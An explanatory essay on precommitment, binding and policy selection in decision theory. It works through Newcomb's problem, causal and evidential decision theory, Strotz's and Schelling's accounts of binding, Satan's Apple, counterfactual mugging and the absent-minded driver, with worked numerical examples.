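# Precommitment and self-modification in decision theory: can an agent choose its own decision procedure, and what if that procedure is already fixed?

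## What are acts, policies, dispositions and decision theories?

Decision theory studies which choices are rational for an agent, given what it believes and wants. Most of the theory concerns a single choice at one moment, but some of its hardest problems concern choices about later choices. A smoker who throws away her cigarettes tonight makes it less likely that she will smoke tomorrow. This is a precommitment, a step that guarantees a particular later act or makes it more likely. Self-modification goes further by changing the process that will produce all the agent's later acts. Whether either is rational, and whether an agent that has done neither can still behave as if it had, depends on a few easily confused distinctions and on how one interprets a thought experiment called Newcomb's problem.

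### Expected utility, causal and evidential

Utilities are numbers that measure how much an agent values each possible outcome. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On the standard view, a rational agent picks an act whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any alternative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. To use invented numbers, suppose passing is worth 100 to her, failing is worth 0, and the effort of studying subtracts 10. Her chance of passing is 0.8 if she studies and 0.4 if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, and not studying has 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40, so she should study.

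The student in the example reasons differently. She thinks that she will either pass or fail, and that studying is wasted effort whether she passes (90 against 100) or fails (−10 against 0). She concludes that she should not study. This is a dominance argument, which favors one option because it is better than the other in every possible state of the world. It fails here because studying changes how likely each state is. The same form of argument appears in Newcomb's problem, where it is much harder to say whether anything is wrong with it and, if so, what.

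"The chance of passing if she studies" is ambiguous, and the two main decision theories interpret it differently. It can mean the probability that she passes given that she has studied, or the probability that she would pass as a result of studying. For exams the two numbers are usually close, but they can differ. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but the first toss has no effect on the second.

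Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes the phrase in the first sense: an agent should choose the act that it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. Causal decision theory (CDT) takes it in the second: an agent should choose the act whose expected causal effects are best. The philosopher Christopher Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes both theories with a single formula:

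EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w)

The sum runs over all the ways w that the world might be, and u(w) is the utility of each. The term cr(w : a) stands for the agent's confidence in w, supposing that it performs act a. If this is an ordinary conditional probability, the formula gives EDT. In CDT, it is instead how likely the agent thinks w would be if it performed a, holding fixed whatever a does not influence.

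The smoking lesion problem shows why anyone would want the second version. In this problem, a genetic lesion inclines people to smoke and also raises their risk of cancer. In many tellings, smoking itself is harmless. An agent's smoking then suggests that she has the lesion, but does not raise her risk of cancer. If she enjoys smoking, she should smoke according to CDT but abstain on a simple application of EDT. The statistician Arvid Sjölander, who uses the example throughout *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), regards it as fairly uncontroversial, but Newcomb's problem, which has a similar structure, has divided philosophers for more than fifty years.

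### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor with a good record has predicted the choice. If it predicted one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box; if it predicted two-boxing, it left that box empty. The agent knows all of this except the prediction.

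| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the agent cares only about the money, in proportion to its amount, and that the predictor is right with probability R, whichever way people choose. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the evidential sums. Given that the agent takes one box, the million is there with probability R, so one-boxing has an expected value of R × $1,000,000. Given that the agent takes both, the million is there only if the predictor erred, so two-boxing has an expected value of $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. One-boxing comes out ahead when

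R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

which rearranges to 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. With R at 0.9, EDT values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000.

The causal calculation does not use R, because the predictor has already filled the boxes, or not, and nothing the agent does now will change that. Let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the opaque box. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which equals p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so CDT favours two-boxing however accurate the predictor is. This is the student's dominance argument again, except that here the act does not affect the probabilities of the two states.

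The causal argument for taking both boxes applies even if the predictor is perfect. Someone who takes one box is then certain to get the million, but Howard Sobel and other causal theorists reply that she would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both. Nozick, who favoured taking both, thought that opinions would divide only when the predictor was almost certain to be right, and he presumed that everybody would take both at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal doubts that, and an evidentialist would still take one box at 0.6, because its expected value is $600,000, compared with $401,000 for taking both.

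The threshold of 0.5005 applies only if the agent has no private information that makes the general accuracy figure a poor guide to her own case. Neal illustrates this with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), in which an oracle called Cassandra is right 99 per cent of the time. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra asked her only whether she was one. The contestant knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that her opaque box is empty. Once she knows that, EDT no longer favours one-boxing, whatever Cassandra's record. In a proper Newcomb problem, the agent's choice must give her evidence about the box that she does not already have.

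One-boxers leave Newcomb's problem richer on average, which many philosophers count against causal decision theory (CDT). Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. This dispute is easier to judge once we know what each side is calling rational.

### Five objects of judgement

The simplest candidate is an act, which is one thing the agent does at one moment of choice, such as taking only the opaque box. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Meacham uses a similar notion, a "comprehensive strategy", which assigns to every decision problem one of the acts available in it. In the standard Newcomb problem the agent sees the same closed box whatever the forecast was, so a policy for that problem assigns only one act, such as taking one box, and looks just like an act. But the two still differ, because one can ask on Monday, before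 any act is available, which policy would be best for a choice on Wednesday.

A policy is also an abstract object, so it can be excellent even if nobody follows it. A disposition, by contrast, is a particular agent's standing tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, whether or not the agent chose to have it. Dispositions matter so much in this literature because a predictor might detect them. In the model of Newcomb's problem in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), the act and the prediction match because they have a common cause, the agent's disposition. The act itself does not influence the prediction.

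People confuse decision procedures with decision theories more often than they confuse the other terms. A decision procedure is the process that produces an agent's acts, such as careful calculation, habit, or asking someone else what to do. A decision theory is a general claim about which act is rational, given the agent's beliefs and aims. The philosopher William MacAskill explains the difference with chess in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Checkmate is the standard for who has won, but a player who thinks only about that standard will play badly, and does better with rules of thumb such as keeping the queen back early on. Likewise, an agent could always do what CDT recommends without having heard of it. Meacham states that decision theory, as he understands it, concerns which acts one ought to perform, not how one ought to reason.

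One example shows how far the five judgements can differ for a single agent. Clara believes CDT but does not use it. When money is involved, she follows her grandmother's rule of never taking everything on offer. The rule has given her a rather unreliable tendency to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The predictor notices this tendency and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. Clara takes only that box and gets the money.

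Suppose CDT is correct. Her act was then a mistake, because the million was already there and she left $1,000 behind. One-boxing was still the best policy for her to have on the day of the examination, if the predictor responds to what people are like. Her disposition was worth having but weaker than it should have been, since a predictor who saw more of her doubts might have left the box empty. Her decision procedure was poor, all things considered, because the grandmother's rule also makes her turn down pay rises and very few people meet a predictor. The theory she believes, CDT, is true, though it played no part in what she did. Someone who thinks EDT is correct would reverse the verdicts on the act and the theory but could keep the other three.

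Causal theorists do hold views like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can agree that a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, but still hold that one-boxing itself is irrational. They can also say that someone who two-boxes without having prepared acts rationally in circumstances that an earlier failure created.

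In the forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell uses envy to separate dispositions from acts. Rachel, a two-boxer, wishes she had had the disposition of her one-boxing friend Irene while the predictor was looking, and had then taken both boxes. She does not wish she had made Irene's choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Chappell is answering, thinks Rachel envies only the choice, and he treats never envying another person's choice as a mark of rationality. If the predictor is good enough, Rachel's wish is close to impossible to satisfy, because a disposition that reliably gives way at the last moment is a disposition to two-box. That does not refute Chappell, whose claim is about what would be rational if she had the chance.

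Ranking decision theories by their results requires an extra specification because, as Sjölander points out, the evidential and causal formulas rank acts, not the theories behind them. He compares theories by what would happen if a policy-maker could set the theory that a whole population follows. In Newcomb's problem, switching everyone from EDT to CDT gains each person the $1,000 in the transparent box. It may also raise the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing by some amount Δ, which costs each person Δ × $1,000,000 on average. CDT therefore does better if Δ is below 0.001, and EDT does better if it is above. A predictor who goes only by age, sex and schooling would not notice the switch, so Δ would be zero. One who picks up signs of how people reason, such as eye movements or neural activity, could push Δ close to 1. The comparison shows which theory a population would do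 better following, given a certain kind of predictor, but not which theory is true.

### Three times

When we make a judgement matters as much as what we are judging. Neal describes the procedure in separate stages. The participant first spends time in an examination room. The predictor then makes its forecast and fills the boxes, after which nobody can change their contents. The participant goes into a second room only after that, and she can deliberate there for as long as she likes before choosing.

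Before the prediction, the contents of the opaque box are not yet fixed. If the participant can make herself a reliable one-boxer then, and the predictor notices, her change helps cause the million to be there. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, including about people who have recently changed, the expected payoffs are again $900,000 for one-boxers and $101,000 for two-boxers. The difference is now an effect of her changing, so CDT and EDT agree that she should become a one-boxer.

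Between the prediction and the choice, the participant can still change her mind, swear an oath, or send a friend to collect the boxes with firm instructions. These may affect what she takes, but not what is in the opaque box. An oath to one-box would have been worth a fortune before the prediction, but by causal reasoning it now costs her $1,000. Neal regards this interval as essential to the problem, because any earlier thinking might have influenced the prediction. He cites Wolfgang Spohn (2011), who holds that the decision precedes the prediction even if the participant has never considered the question, because deliberation only brings out a view that was already latent in her. Neal replies that people do reconsider, and sometimes reach quite a different conclusion. His reply is plausible about people, but a predictor with a high success rate must also be foreseeing most of those changes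 of mind.

When an agent faces a choice, only the act is left to decide. CDT and EDT, as philosophers usually state them, evaluate the options at this point, and this is where they conflict.

Most disputes about precommitment and self-modification depend on which of the five objects someone is judging, and at which of the three times. "Become a one-boxer", as advice on Monday before the examination, is compatible with "take both boxes" as advice on Wednesday, and a causal theorist can give both. The harder disagreement is over whether Monday's verdict carries over to Wednesday's act. MacAskill borrows a relevant distinction from ethics. A theory is direct about acts if it judges them by their own consequences, and indirect if it judges them by their conformity to something else, as the philosopher Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism judges acts by whether they fit the best set of rules. CDT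 is direct about acts. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposes that an agent should choose as if fixing the output of its decision function wherever anything runs or models that function. MacAskill complains that he cannot tell whether this theory (FDT) is direct or indirect. Someone who thinks that an act is rational because it belongs to the best policy, or flows from the best disposition, needs to argue that the verdict on the policy or disposition should settle the verdict on the act. A causal theorist needs to explain why a rational agent should want, on Monday, to be someone who will act irrationally on Wednesday.

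## Why would a rational agent bind itself in advance?

Most people who bind themselves do so because they expect to want something different later, or because they are dealing with somebody who will react to what they seem likely to do, not because they face a predictor. Economists had explained both motives by 1956, well before Nozick wrote about Newcomb's problem.

### Foreseen changes of preference

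Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and live. He knows their song will make him want to go to them, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The economist Strotz (1955) used that order as the epigraph to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* and showed that ordinary impatience can put a person in much the same position.

His consumer has a fixed stock of goods to use up over some period, and she faces no uncertainty about her future desires or means. At time τ she ranks her possible plans by

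Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) × u(C(t), t) dt

Here C(t) is her consumption at time t, u is her enjoyment from it, and λ is a weight that depends on how far t is from the present, so the weight on a given date can change as that date approaches. Strotz proves that she will still endorse her original plan at every later date if and only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, meaning she discounts the future at a constant rate.

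Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives full weight to this year's enjoyment, 0.6 to next year's and 0.5 to the following year's. In 1956 she compares 10 units of enjoyment in 1957 with 14 units in 1958. These count for 6 and 7, so she plans to wait. When 1957 arrives, the 10 units count for 10 and the 14 units for only 8.4, so she doesn't wait. If she had discounted by a constant factor of 0.8 a year, she would have chosen to wait both times, by 8.96 to 8 in 1956 and by 11.2 to 10 in 1957.

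According to Strotz, someone who foresees this can precommit, by ruling out the tempting option or attaching a penalty to it. Or she can use what he calls consistent planning, which means discarding any plan she won't keep and choosing the best of the rest. In the example, she would accept in 1956 that she will take the 10 units. Precommitment gets her the better result by her 1956 standards, so she should be willing to give up something for it. Strotz thought people did this all the time. They joined Christmas savings clubs that paid poor interest, and he had his own nine-month salary spread over twelve months, although he admitted he could have used the interest.

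He thinks it is rational for her both to drop yesterday's plan today and to try today to control what she does tomorrow. He writes that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals". On this view, the woman who buys the device and the woman it restrains have different aims, and binding oneself is a lot like restraining somebody else.

### Influence on other people

A bargainer whose preferences never change can also gain by binding himself. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. If he says he won't go higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows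 about the bet, and who prefers $16,000 to no sale, has to accept.

Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, though not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he continually saw it confirmed.

An agent may also bind itself to make a threat credible. A union may threaten a costly strike over a few cents an hour, although it would prefer not to strike, even after the employer refuses. If it can bind itself to strike when refused, and the employer knows this, the employer will probably give in and there will be no strike. Schelling points out that the more certain it is that the threatener would carry out the threat, the less likely he is to have to. Promises are hard to make credible for a similar reason, because keeping one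 usually means giving something up after the other side has already done its part. Schwarz remarks in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that game theory is full of rational agents who do badly because they cannot make credible threats or assurances.

The most extreme example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Parfit named it after Schelling. A robber tells a householder to open the safe where he keeps his gold within five minutes or see his children shot one by one. Giving up the gold is also dangerous, because the robber would then want to kill the witnesses. The householder takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. He begs the robber to go on torturing him, and since threats no longer work on him, the robber can only flee. Parfit argues that taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory, even though the man behaved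 very irrationally under its influence.

### Predictors

Schelling's tactics depend on communication. The buyer must show the seller his bet, and if he can't, binding himself gains him nothing. But some agents face someone who will find out what they are going to do without being told.

Parfit's hitchhiker is the usual example. His car breaks down in a desert, and the only other driver around stops. The hitchhiker has no money with him, but promises a large reward if the driver takes him home. However, he can't lie convincingly, and he knows that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he can't honestly promise to pay. The driver can tell, and leaves him in the desert.

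The hitchhiker would gladly pay for a way to bind himself to paying the driver. EDT doesn't remove this need, because by the time he has to pay he already knows that he is safe, and paying gives him no further good news. Under both EDT and CDT, then, he should keep his money at that point, and if the driver foresees this, he is left stranded. The toxin puzzle raises the question of whether he could avoid this just by forming an intention to pay. In that puzzle, the prize is for intending to drink something unpleasant, not for drinking it.

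Parfit uses such cases to examine the self-interest theory, the view that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. He argues that if a person would be better off with a disposition to act sometimes against his own interests, and can acquire one, the theory implies that it would be irrational not to acquire it. Someone who believes the theory but doesn't change, and suffers as a result, has no grounds to blame the theory. Parfit compares him to a patient who ignores his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate and dies.

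In Newcomb's problem we can put a price on binding. Suppose that a CDT agent, who values money in proportion to its amount, learns on Monday that a predictor with 99 per cent accuracy will examine her on Tuesday. If she does nothing she will take both boxes on Wednesday, and her expected winnings are

$1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

If she binds herself to take only the opaque box, they are

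0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Binding herself would cause the increase in her expected payoff, so by CDT's standard she should pay up to $979,000 to do it. For a predictor with accuracy R, the maximum is (2R − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000, or $799,000 at 90 per cent and zero at 50.05 per cent. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, she would pay up to $1,000 to get out of the commitment.

The figure of $979,000 assumes that she is indifferent to risk. One time in a hundred she will pay that sum and find the box empty, so anyone averse to risk should offer less. The figure also assumes that the predictor is no more accurate about people who have bound themselves than about everyone else. If it could see the device and never made a mistake about it, binding would bring in the full million, and she should pay up to $989,000.

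Schwarz denies that the value of binding makes one-boxing a rational choice. By Wednesday, a bound agent is in effect an automaton. She ends up with one box because she is executing Monday's plan, without deciding anything.

### What binding costs

Strotz argued that people don't bind themselves more often, despite the benefits, because they don't know exactly what they will want or what opportunities will come up. They also pay for options that let them choose later, which are the opposite of commitments. Schelling's buyer could lose a house because of his bet. If a rival offers $17,000, the bet stops the buyer from outbidding him, even though the purchase would still have left the buyer almost $3,000 better off.

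The device itself may be hard to arrange, and one that is easy to arrange may not hold. As Schelling notes, the seller can visit the third party, offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to accept $16,000 if he refuses. Bets with many different people would be harder to undo, but also harder to arrange. Binding can also fail if both sides do it. When two bargainers negotiate by post and each signs an irrevocable offer before the other's letter arrives, they may commit themselves to incompatible prices and lose a sale that both wanted.

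Binding oneself to a general rule before knowing which situations will come up has a further drawback. Schwarz illustrates this with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as before, but a demon has put the million in the opaque box only if it detected that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everybody should take both boxes here. An agent disposed to one-box in the original problem then gets $1,000, and one disposed to two-box gets $1,001,000. A more finely tuned rule wouldn't help, because the demon rewards what the agent would do in the other problem.

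If the demon is also right 99 per cent of the time, a prior commitment to one-boxing costs an average of $980,000 in Newcomb's Revenge ($991,000 minus $11,000) and gains an average of $979,000 in Newcomb's problem. It therefore pays only if the agent is at least slightly more likely to meet the original predictor than the demon. Schwarz thinks neither is more far-fetched than the other. One reader commented on his post that people reward trustworthiness all the time, whereas demons who punish it are rare. That seems to me true of ordinary life, but Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity and their reputation, so many everyday cases may not be Newcomb problems.

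### Satan's Apple

Satan's Apple, a puzzle from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), involves none of these motives. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. Eve may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave Eden. Her preferences stay the same throughout, and nobody predicts her choices or reacts to her plans.

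Meacham makes the first piece half the apple and worth 1/2 to Eve, the second worth 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on, while expulsion is worth −10. If she takes only finitely many of the other pieces, taking piece n gains her 1/2ⁿ and leaves her in Eden. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she is expelled anyway, and taking piece n still gains her 1/2ⁿ. Every piece is therefore worth taking, whatever she does about the rest. But if she takes them all, she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refusing every piece would have left her with 0.

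Arntzenius and colleagues see no great difficulty if Eve has to choose all her pieces at once. She should take some large finite number. No finite number is best, since one more piece would always be better, but taking a million pieces is plainly better than taking all of them.

When she chooses piece by piece, whether she should take the first piece depends on how she expects that choice to affect her later ones. If she is confident that taking it would lead her to take all the others, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse. If she is sure that no choice of hers will influence any later one, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece and lose Eden. Resolving to stop after a million pieces wouldn't save her, because she could reconsider at the next piece, which would still be worth taking.

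To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece for her. Adviser 37 knows he can't affect the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and each of the others should do the same for their own piece. The comparison is fair only if Eve at one moment is related to Eve at the next as one adviser is to another. Strotz also pictured a person as a series of selves over time, but his selves wanted different things, while Eve's all want the same thing.

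She could avoid this outcome by binding herself, at the first offer, to take only the first hundred pieces, which would give her almost the whole apple. The commitment would have to be extremely strong, though. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the observation that if she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later piece, independent of the others, she would take infinitely many pieces with probability 1.

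Weaker forms of precommitment are enough in some cases. Arntzenius and colleagues describe Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is always indifferent and might say "0" every time. If he could have formed an intention at the start that made success more likely, they think he was irrational not to form it. If he had no such ability, he made no irrational decision.

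### An extra option or extra willpower

Meacham points out that "the ability to bind oneself" can mean having an extra option, such as a button that settles all of one's later acts, or having extra willpower, so that one reliably carries out one's plans. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, considered self-control the essence of the problem and complained that economists, most notably Strotz, had discussed precommitment without dealing with self-control directly.

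Meacham defines the extra option with a decision tree. Each node is a decision problem, consisting of the agent's degrees of belief, her utilities and the acts open to her, and each branch is one of those acts. Meacham then adds to every node one new act for each comprehensive strategy, which leads directly to the outcome the agent would have reached from that node by following the strategy, and calls the enlarged tree the binding closure of the original. An agent can bind herself, in this sense, if she is in such a tree. At the first piece of apple, Eve originally has two acts, taking and refusing. In the binding closure she also has infinitely many others, including "take a hundred pieces and stop", which has a value of 1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰.

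Meacham argues that Arntzenius and colleagues must have the extra option in mind, because they say that binding helps agents who follow standard decision theory. Willpower alone wouldn't help those agents. If Eve resolves to do what standard theory recommends at each piece, she will take every piece and be expelled from Eden. If she resolves to stop at a hundred pieces and does, she is no longer following standard theory at piece 101. Meacham concedes in a note that an iron will could instead be described as the power to choose a whole course of action in a single act, which would make it an extra option. The difference between the two descriptions is whether Eve still has a choice to make at piece 101.

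### The Binding Principle

Arntzenius and colleagues don't blame decision theory for Eve's ruin. They argue that rational agents who can't bind themselves are exploited in certain situations, and that this inability is not a defect of rationality. Meacham generalizes this into the Binding Principle, which says that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He reports that Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed his reading.

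The principle needs a restriction, which Adam Elga suggested. A theory might require agents to maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimise it if they can't. It would give absurd results only for agents who can't bind themselves, but nobody would excuse it for that reason. Meacham therefore limits the principle to theories whose recommendations depend only on the agent's current beliefs, utilities and available acts.

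Even with that restriction, it affects more than Eve. Causal theorists sometimes answer the argument that one-boxers end up richer with cases in which evidentialists end up poorer. In one case from Arntzenius, an agent bets on ten baseball games, each of which the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the agent will win it. Whichever announcement the agent hears, betting on the Red Sox looks better to an evidentialist, so an evidentialist can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A causal theorist ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

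An evidentialist who could bind herself would commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing any announcement, so the Binding Principle removes this objection to EDT. The principle doesn't help CDT if Newcomb's predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, since she can't bind herself early enough to affect it. This is awkward for Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal theorists.

Meacham rejects the principle because adding binding acts to a decision problem produces a different problem. A theory's good performance in the new problem doesn't excuse its bad performance in the original, where Eve can't bind herself.

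Meacham supports this with a parallel case, Death in Damascus. A man must choose between spending tomorrow in Damascus or in Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has already made an appointment to meet him in one of them. If he leans towards Aleppo, he has reason to think that Death will be there, so CDT favours Damascus, and vice versa. Some causal theorists reply that the trouble disappears if he can perform a mixed act, which leaves the choice to a chance device. But this changes the case a great deal, because the device helps only if Death can't predict its result, and the man then has a 50 per cent chance of survival where before he had almost none. Meacham finds it implausible that CDT's difficulties in the original case don't count because they vanish for people who have such a device. Omniscience would be useful too, he says, but nobody thinks this excuses a theory's bad advice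 to people who lack it.

A defender might reply that we can't blame a theory for failing to do the impossible. Meacham agrees that Eve's fate wouldn't count against any one theory if every theory led non-binding agents to disaster, but some theories don't. Under his own cohesive decision theory, agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do, and Eve is permitted to stop. Theories by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen go further and require her to stop if she has planned to.

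Schwarz accepts the parallel with mixed acts but draws the opposite conclusion. He has argued elsewhere that ideally rational agents must be able to randomise, and he is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that they must also be able to bind themselves. This goes further than Arntzenius and colleagues, who hold that Eve can be perfectly rational without being able to bind herself. It would also make decision theory a theory of agents quite unlike us. Meacham objects to the same requirement for mixed acts, arguing that we want to know how people like ourselves should act.

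Arntzenius and colleagues have a better reply, which is to deny that rationality imposes any standards on a sequence of choices beyond the standards for each choice in it. They argue that people decide one thing at a time, and that someone whose every decision is rational cannot be faulted. Any theory that keeps Eve in Eden must at some point allow her to refuse a piece that would have left her better off whatever she did afterwards. If she stops after a hundred pieces, refusing the next one loses her 1/2¹⁰¹ of a unit and gains her nothing. The loss is tiny, but it is the same kind that a one-boxer accepts when she leaves the $1,000 behind.

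But their reply may also excuse preferences that philosophers often call irrational because they expose a person to a money pump, a series of trades that she finds acceptable one by one but that together leave her worse off. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a paper on puzzles of this type, points out that agents like Eve are vulnerable to a money pump although nothing seems wrong with their preferences. It concludes that money pump arguments are invalid if binding and the other proposed solutions fail. The Binding Principle also challenges these arguments, because a woman who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could escape the pump by binding herself at the outset to refuse the trades. Anyone who excuses Eve's decision theory because she can bind herself needs to explain why the same excuse doesn't apply to this woman's preferences.

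## When does choosing a policy give a different answer from choosing an act?

Eve's trouble came from having infinitely many choices to make. When an agent has only a few choices and nobody is predicting her, she usually gains nothing by settling her policy in advance, because she would end up with the same acts if she waited to see what happens and then did whatever looked best. The short proof of this shows which assumptions must fail before the best policy and the best act can differ.

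### The ordinary case

A farmer has to decide whether to cut her hay today or wait a week. Cutting is worth 100 to her if the weather stays dry and 0 if it rains, and waiting is worth 60 either way. She will look at her barometer first. To use invented numbers, these are the chances of each combination:

| | Barometer falling | Barometer steady |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Dry | 0.1 | 0.5 |

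She has four policies, because she can cut or wait on each reading. If the barometer is falling, cutting adds 0.1 × 100 = 10 to the value of her policy and waiting adds 0.4 × 60 = 24. If it is steady, cutting adds 0.5 × 100 = 50 and waiting adds 0.6 × 60 = 36. What she would do on one reading doesn't affect the figures for the other, so she can choose the better act for each reading separately. Her best policy is to wait if the barometer is falling and cut if it is steady, for a total of 24 + 50 = 74.

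She would have done the same without a plan. If she saw the barometer fall, she would put the chance of dry weather at 0.1/0.4, or 25 per cent. Cutting would then be worth 25 and waiting 60.

In general, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σₒ P(o) × [ Σₛ P(s | o) × u(s, π(o)) ]

Here o ranges over the agent's possible observations, s over the possible states of the world, and π(o) is the act that the policy assigns to o. Each bracket is the expected utility of that act after the agent updates on o. No other part of the policy appears in it, so we can maximise each bracket separately. Since the weights P(o) are fixed and never negative, the policy that chooses the best act for every observation is the best policy overall.

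The proof treats the probabilities as fixed and lets the payoff depend only on the state and the act performed. It therefore assumes that the state, the agent's observations and the payoff in one branch don't depend on what she would do in another. This assumption holds when she is reading a barometer, but often fails when a predictor is involved.

### Counterfactual mugging

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an honest being called Omega, which can predict what an agent would do, tells her it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 on tails. Her answer has no other consequences.

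Before the toss, a policy of paying on tails is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once she knows that the coin came up tails, paying just loses her $100. The separation proof fails because her payoff on heads depends on the act her policy assigns to tails. If she maximises the tails bracket alone, she leaves out everything that act is worth in the other branch. Omega doesn't have to be perfect for this to happen. If it is right with probability R whichever policy she has, paying is the better policy whenever R is above 0.505.

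Under both CDT and EDT, she should refuse. Paying can't cause her to receive the $10,000, and because she already knows that the coin came up tails, it isn't evidence that she will receive it either. The two theories give different answers in a symmetric version. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives her $10,000 if she would also have paid on the other result. An agent who always pays gets $9,900 for certain, and one who always refuses gets nothing. Under CDT, she should still refuse, since what she does after heads has no effect on what she would have done after tails. Under EDT, she should pay, provided she regards paying on heads as good evidence that she would have paid on tails.

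### The argument for policy selection

An agent's policy can also affect what the agent observes. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market and a researcher who can predict its behavior perfectly from its source code. The researcher has a virus that, once released, would cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day. He is very risk-averse, so he will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

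Once the virus is out, the agent is better off paying than refusing. A CDT agent therefore pays, and the researcher, who foresees this, releases the virus. An agent whose policy is to refuse never faces the demand. Someone using CDT to decide which agent to build for this situation would choose the one that refuses.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent should find the best policy and then take the act it assigns to what the agent has observed, a method they call policy selection. Under updateless theories, even an agent who has already seen the virus or the coin should use it. Soares and Fallenstein accept that updating is usually the best policy, but claim that policy selection does better wherever the two methods differ, because an agent who selects policies can always behave like one who updates, but not vice versa.

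As a claim about ex ante value, this is close to a truism, because the best policy must be at least as good as the one that updating produces. It doesn't settle what the agent should do once the virus is out, when refusing costs the agent an extra $50 million. It also assumes that an agent comparing policies can settle on the best one, which is doubtful if the agent compares them causally.

### The absent-minded driver

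Choosing a policy can give a different answer from choosing an act even when no predictor is involved. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man planning his drive home. The motorway has two exits. The first leads somewhere dangerous, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he gets 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

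The driver would like to take the second exit, but no policy available to him achieves this, because a policy must assign the same act to both exits. Always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1, so he plans to continue. When he comes to an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be either one. Leaving now would then be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, twice the value of his plan. He wants to change the plan, even though his preferences are the same and he has learned nothing unexpected. But if he infers that he would also have left at the previous exit, he must be at the first one, where he should continue. This returns him to his original plan, and the same argument for leaving applies again.

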